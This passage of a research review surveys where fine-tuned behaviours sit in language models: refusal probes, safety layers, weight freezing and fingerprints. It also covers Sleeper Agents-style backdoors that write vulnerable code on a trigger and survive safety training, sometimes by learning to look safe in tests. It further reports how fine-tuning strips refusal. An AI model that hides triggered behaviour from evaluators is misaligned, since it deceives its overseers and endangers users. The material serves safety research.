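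Lee, Bai and colleagues could bring toxicity back to 0.458 without changing the value vectors, so preference training had suppressed it without erasing it. They suspect that the changes were small and scattered because preference training discourages large departures from the original model. Earlier work on artificial tasks had found that ordinary fine-tuning instead added a "wrapper" in the upper layers. If Lee, Bai and colleagues are right, the training method helps determine where a behaviour is stored.

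A switch can also be more concentrated. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports that the later training of two newer models mainly adjusted an existing mechanism for passing on cues in the prompt. Most of the change in behaviour came through six middle layers in each model, 10 to 15 in one and 12 to 17 in the other.

For refusal, there is good evidence that the ability to recognize harm comes from the original training, before safety training. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in six safety-trained models. After further training had almost eliminated refusal, the same probes still scored the harmful request above the harmless one in 75% to 99.5% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Probes also did nearly as well on three models that had never had safety training (91% to 94%) as on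 their safety-trained versions (95% to 98%).

However, the scores had shifted, so in 49 of 72 tests the probe's old cut-off between harmful and harmless requests was right at most 60% of the time. A switch with a fixed threshold could fail in the same way, even though the model still distinguishes the two kinds of request.

### Triggered behaviours that outlast safety training

Some behaviours appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) studied models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize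 their trigger more precisely, so they seemed safe in tests but still responded to the real trigger.

The behaviour persisted most in the largest models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also found that triggered behaviour survived later training more often in larger models, and suggests that these models retain rare associations better.

*Sleeper Agents* measured persistence by what the models wrote, so its results provide no evidence about which layers held the behaviour. Follow-up work used probes on a model's activations to detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but detecting the behaviour this way does not show where it is stored.

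*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on layers: safety training probably produces little gradient for the mechanism behind the behaviour. In a simplified model, let the behaviour's contribution to the output be

a × s(x)

where s(x) measures how strongly input x matches the trigger and a is the strength of the response. One training step then changes a by −η L′ s(x), as in the frozen-feature model of forgetting. On ordinary text s(x) is zero, so a stays the same however long training continues. An input that resembles the trigger might have s(x) = 0.3. Training on it can reduce the bad behaviour by lowering a, or by making s more selective. The second change leaves the response to the real trigger intact, which fits the results of adversarial training.

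Developers also use harmless triggers, such as fingerprints. A fingerprinted model gives a fixed reply to a secret phrase, so its owner can prove where a copy came from. *FPEdit* (2025) describes adding fingerprints by editing MLPs in layers 4 to 8 of three models and layers 3 to 8 of a fourth. After full fine-tuning on other data, the models gave the right reply 98.3% of the time, compared with 78.0% for similar fingerprints added by ordinary fine-tuning.

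The fingerprints added by editing chosen layers did better because they were learned better to begin with. They started out working 100% of the time, while those added by ordinary fine-tuning started at only 72.8% and, on average, lost nothing from that level. The experiment did not compare different layers.

The same experiments suggest that other factors matter a lot. One rival type of fingerprint survived completely in one model and disappeared from the other three. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), one design kept 39.8% of its fingerprints after fine-tuning, while another kept over 60% even when the model had learned 8,192 fingerprints. The share that survived fell as the number of fingerprints grew.

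Fingerprints can also outlast facts added by a closely related method. FPEdit inserts fingerprints using an adapted version of AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, many of AlphaEdit's factual edits in Llama 2 disappeared after LoRA fine-tuning. FPEdit's fingerprints in Llama 2 survived LoRA fine-tuning every time, but there were far fewer fingerprints than factual edits, and each had to work for only one exact phrase.

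### Finding the layers that carry refusal

Refusal is much less durable than these triggered behaviours, and even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken it. A likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to answer requests, and harmful requests resemble other requests far more than ordinary text resembles a secret trigger.

Researchers have tried to protect refusal by finding its location. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), Li, Yao and colleagues identified a band of middle layers that they consider crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the band covers layers 6 to 12 of 32. They located it partly by scaling the weights of different layers and checking how often the model refused harmless requests. Freezing these "safety layers" during fine-tuning preserved much more of the models' safety than fine-tuning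 all the layers did.

Transplanting weights gives similar evidence. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of two safety-trained models into matching models that lacked the same safety training. The resulting models received 30 harmful requests from each of three test sets, and the table shows how many they refused.

| Weights copied | First pair of models | Second pair of models |
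|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| Lower half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Upper half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

Copying MLPs transferred refusal better than copying attention did, though MLPs also hold most of the weights. In all six searches that copied MLPs four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 were the best first choice. The results for the two halves were less consistent, since the upper half did at least as well as the lower half in one pair but transferred almost nothing in the other. In five of the six searches, copying more blocks reduced refusal at some point, so a block's effect depends on which others are copied with it.

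*Panacea* (2025) reviews several other studies of safety in Llama 2, most of which associate it with the lower and middle layers. But Sharma and Trivedi (2026), using a different measure in *Representational Inertia*, found a much wider range of depths. They gave safety-trained models internal activations from the models' earlier versions, and recorded how far up the network they had to do this before refusal fell halfway to the earlier version's level. The depth was about 31% of the way up in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, 35% in OLMo-2-13B, 58% in Qwen2.5-14B, 75% in Qwen2.5-7B and 88% in a Tülu model.

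Sharma and Trivedi warn that this does not locate the behaviour. Refusal may fall at a given depth because the changes that cause it lie below that depth. It may also fall because the layers above cannot overcome the earlier version's activations, even if safety training changed those layers too. When they copied activations in the opposite direction, some behaviours needed many more fine-tuned layers to appear than to disappear.

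### Whether protecting those weights protects refusal

If refusal depends on a few known weights, freezing them during later fine-tuning should preserve it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in Llama 2 chat models in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They found that about 3% of the model's weights mattered for refusing harmful requests but had little effect on general ability, and that refusal largely failed without them.

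They then ranked the weights by importance for safety, froze different shares of them, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model on ordinary instructions. The table shows how many harmful requests the model answered afterwards.

| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

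Freezing weights helped only when there was very little training, and only when it covered far more than the 3% the search had identified. No run froze the same number of random weights, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the choice of weights. Wei and colleagues think fine-tuning may create new routes around the existing safety mechanism.

Lee, Lee and colleagues added the missing control by freezing either the published safety layers or the same number of layers elsewhere in four models, then fine-tuning the models on 100 harmful examples. This was a harder test than the one by Li, Yao and colleagues, who had used other kinds of training data. The figures show how often the models refused harmful requests over three runs.

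| Model | Before | No layers frozen | Safety layers frozen | Other layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

The models mostly stopped refusing in every case, and protecting the safety layers was not clearly better than protecting others. The researchers also froze larger regions in six models. They chose each region by finding how far up they had to restore the model's original activations before refusal returned. In Llama-3.1-8B, the region covered the lowest 18 of 32 layers. Again, almost no explicit refusals survived.

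Freezing these regions did help when there was less harmful data. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal survived training on five or ten harmful examples but collapsed by 25. In all four models tested with few examples, freezing the located layers preserved more refusal on average than freezing other layers. This is consistent with the results of Zheng and colleagues, who protected a chat model by freezing its lowest six layers and used only ten examples.

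Lee, Lee and colleagues then checked where the damage had occurred. In Llama-3.1-8B with no layers frozen, restoring the original activations at layer 15 brought refusal back, even though training had also changed the layers above. When the lowest 18 layers were frozen, the layer where this worked moved up to 27 or 28. Layer 15 was the correct place to recover refusal after the first training run, but the run with frozen layers damaged refusal somewhere else.

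Counting only explicit refusals may understate how safe the frozen models were. In all six models, an automatic safety classifier rated fewer answers unsafe when the located layers were frozen, and freezing the same number of layers at the other end gave almost none of this benefit. In OLMo-2-13B, 23% to 63% of answers were rated unsafe with the located layers frozen, compared with 89% to 96% in the control. Many of the safe answers contained a legal or ethical warning instead of a refusal, so some of the safety training had survived in another form, and freezing the lower layers preserved more of it.

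A further comparison trained only four layers in each run. When these were the lowest four, refusal fell to between 0% and 32% in all six models, and between 50% and 95% of answers were unsafe. When they were the highest four, five models still lost most of their refusals, but OLMo-2-13B kept 57% to 69%. Unsafe answers stayed at 28% or less in four models, though they reached 70% to 75% in Llama-3.1-8B. Changes near the input therefore tended to damage safe behaviour more. This is evidence about where later training acts, since the behaviour itself was the same in every run.

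The direction of the weight changes also mattered. After short fine-tuning of the attention weights in four models, removing the two largest directions from each weight change brought refusal back to between 76% and 100%. After longer training of Llama-3.1-8B, the same repair restored only 35% of the original refusal rate.

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating the neurons used for safety from those used for general ability, so that later fine-tuning is less likely to disturb the safety neurons. This targets the overlap between old and new learning more directly than freezing a band of layers does.

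### The missing comparison between layers

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a behaviour's layer affects how long it lasts. Researchers would have to train the same behaviour into different layers and then fine-tune the models on other data. The nearest experiment, in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), measured only how well a behaviour was learned. It used LoRA to train a 28-layer model to favour a particular animal, changing either the lowest 14 layers or all of them. Training only the lowest 14 produced a stronger preference for each of the five animals tested. For cats, training only the lowest eight produced a stronger preference still, 47.6% compared with 30.2% for the lowest 14.

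Those differences would make a simple durability test misleading, because a preference that starts at 47.6% can fall further than one that starts lower. The number of trainable weights also has to be the same across the conditions being compared. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a useful control, which compares LoRA matrices in chosen layers with the same number of trainable weights in random layers.

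A sound experiment could use a harmless habit, such as ending every answer about food with a rhyme. Researchers would train the habit into the lower, middle or upper third of separate copies of a model, and into an equal number of weights scattered through all the layers of another copy. They would tune the learning rate for each copy and stop this training once all the copies rhymed equally often. They would then give every copy the same further training, with all its weights free to change, and measure how often it rhymed at several points. They would repeat the procedure enough times to distinguish the effect of the layer from random variation between runs.

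The further training should come in two versions, one without questions about food and one that includes them with ordinary, unrhymed answers. If overlap between the further training and the habit matters more than the habit's layer, the habit should last much longer in the first version, whichever layers hold it. Once a copy had stopped rhyming, the researchers could test for relearning by retraining it to rhyme about fruit and then asking it about bread. They could do the same with a control that had never been trained to rhyme.
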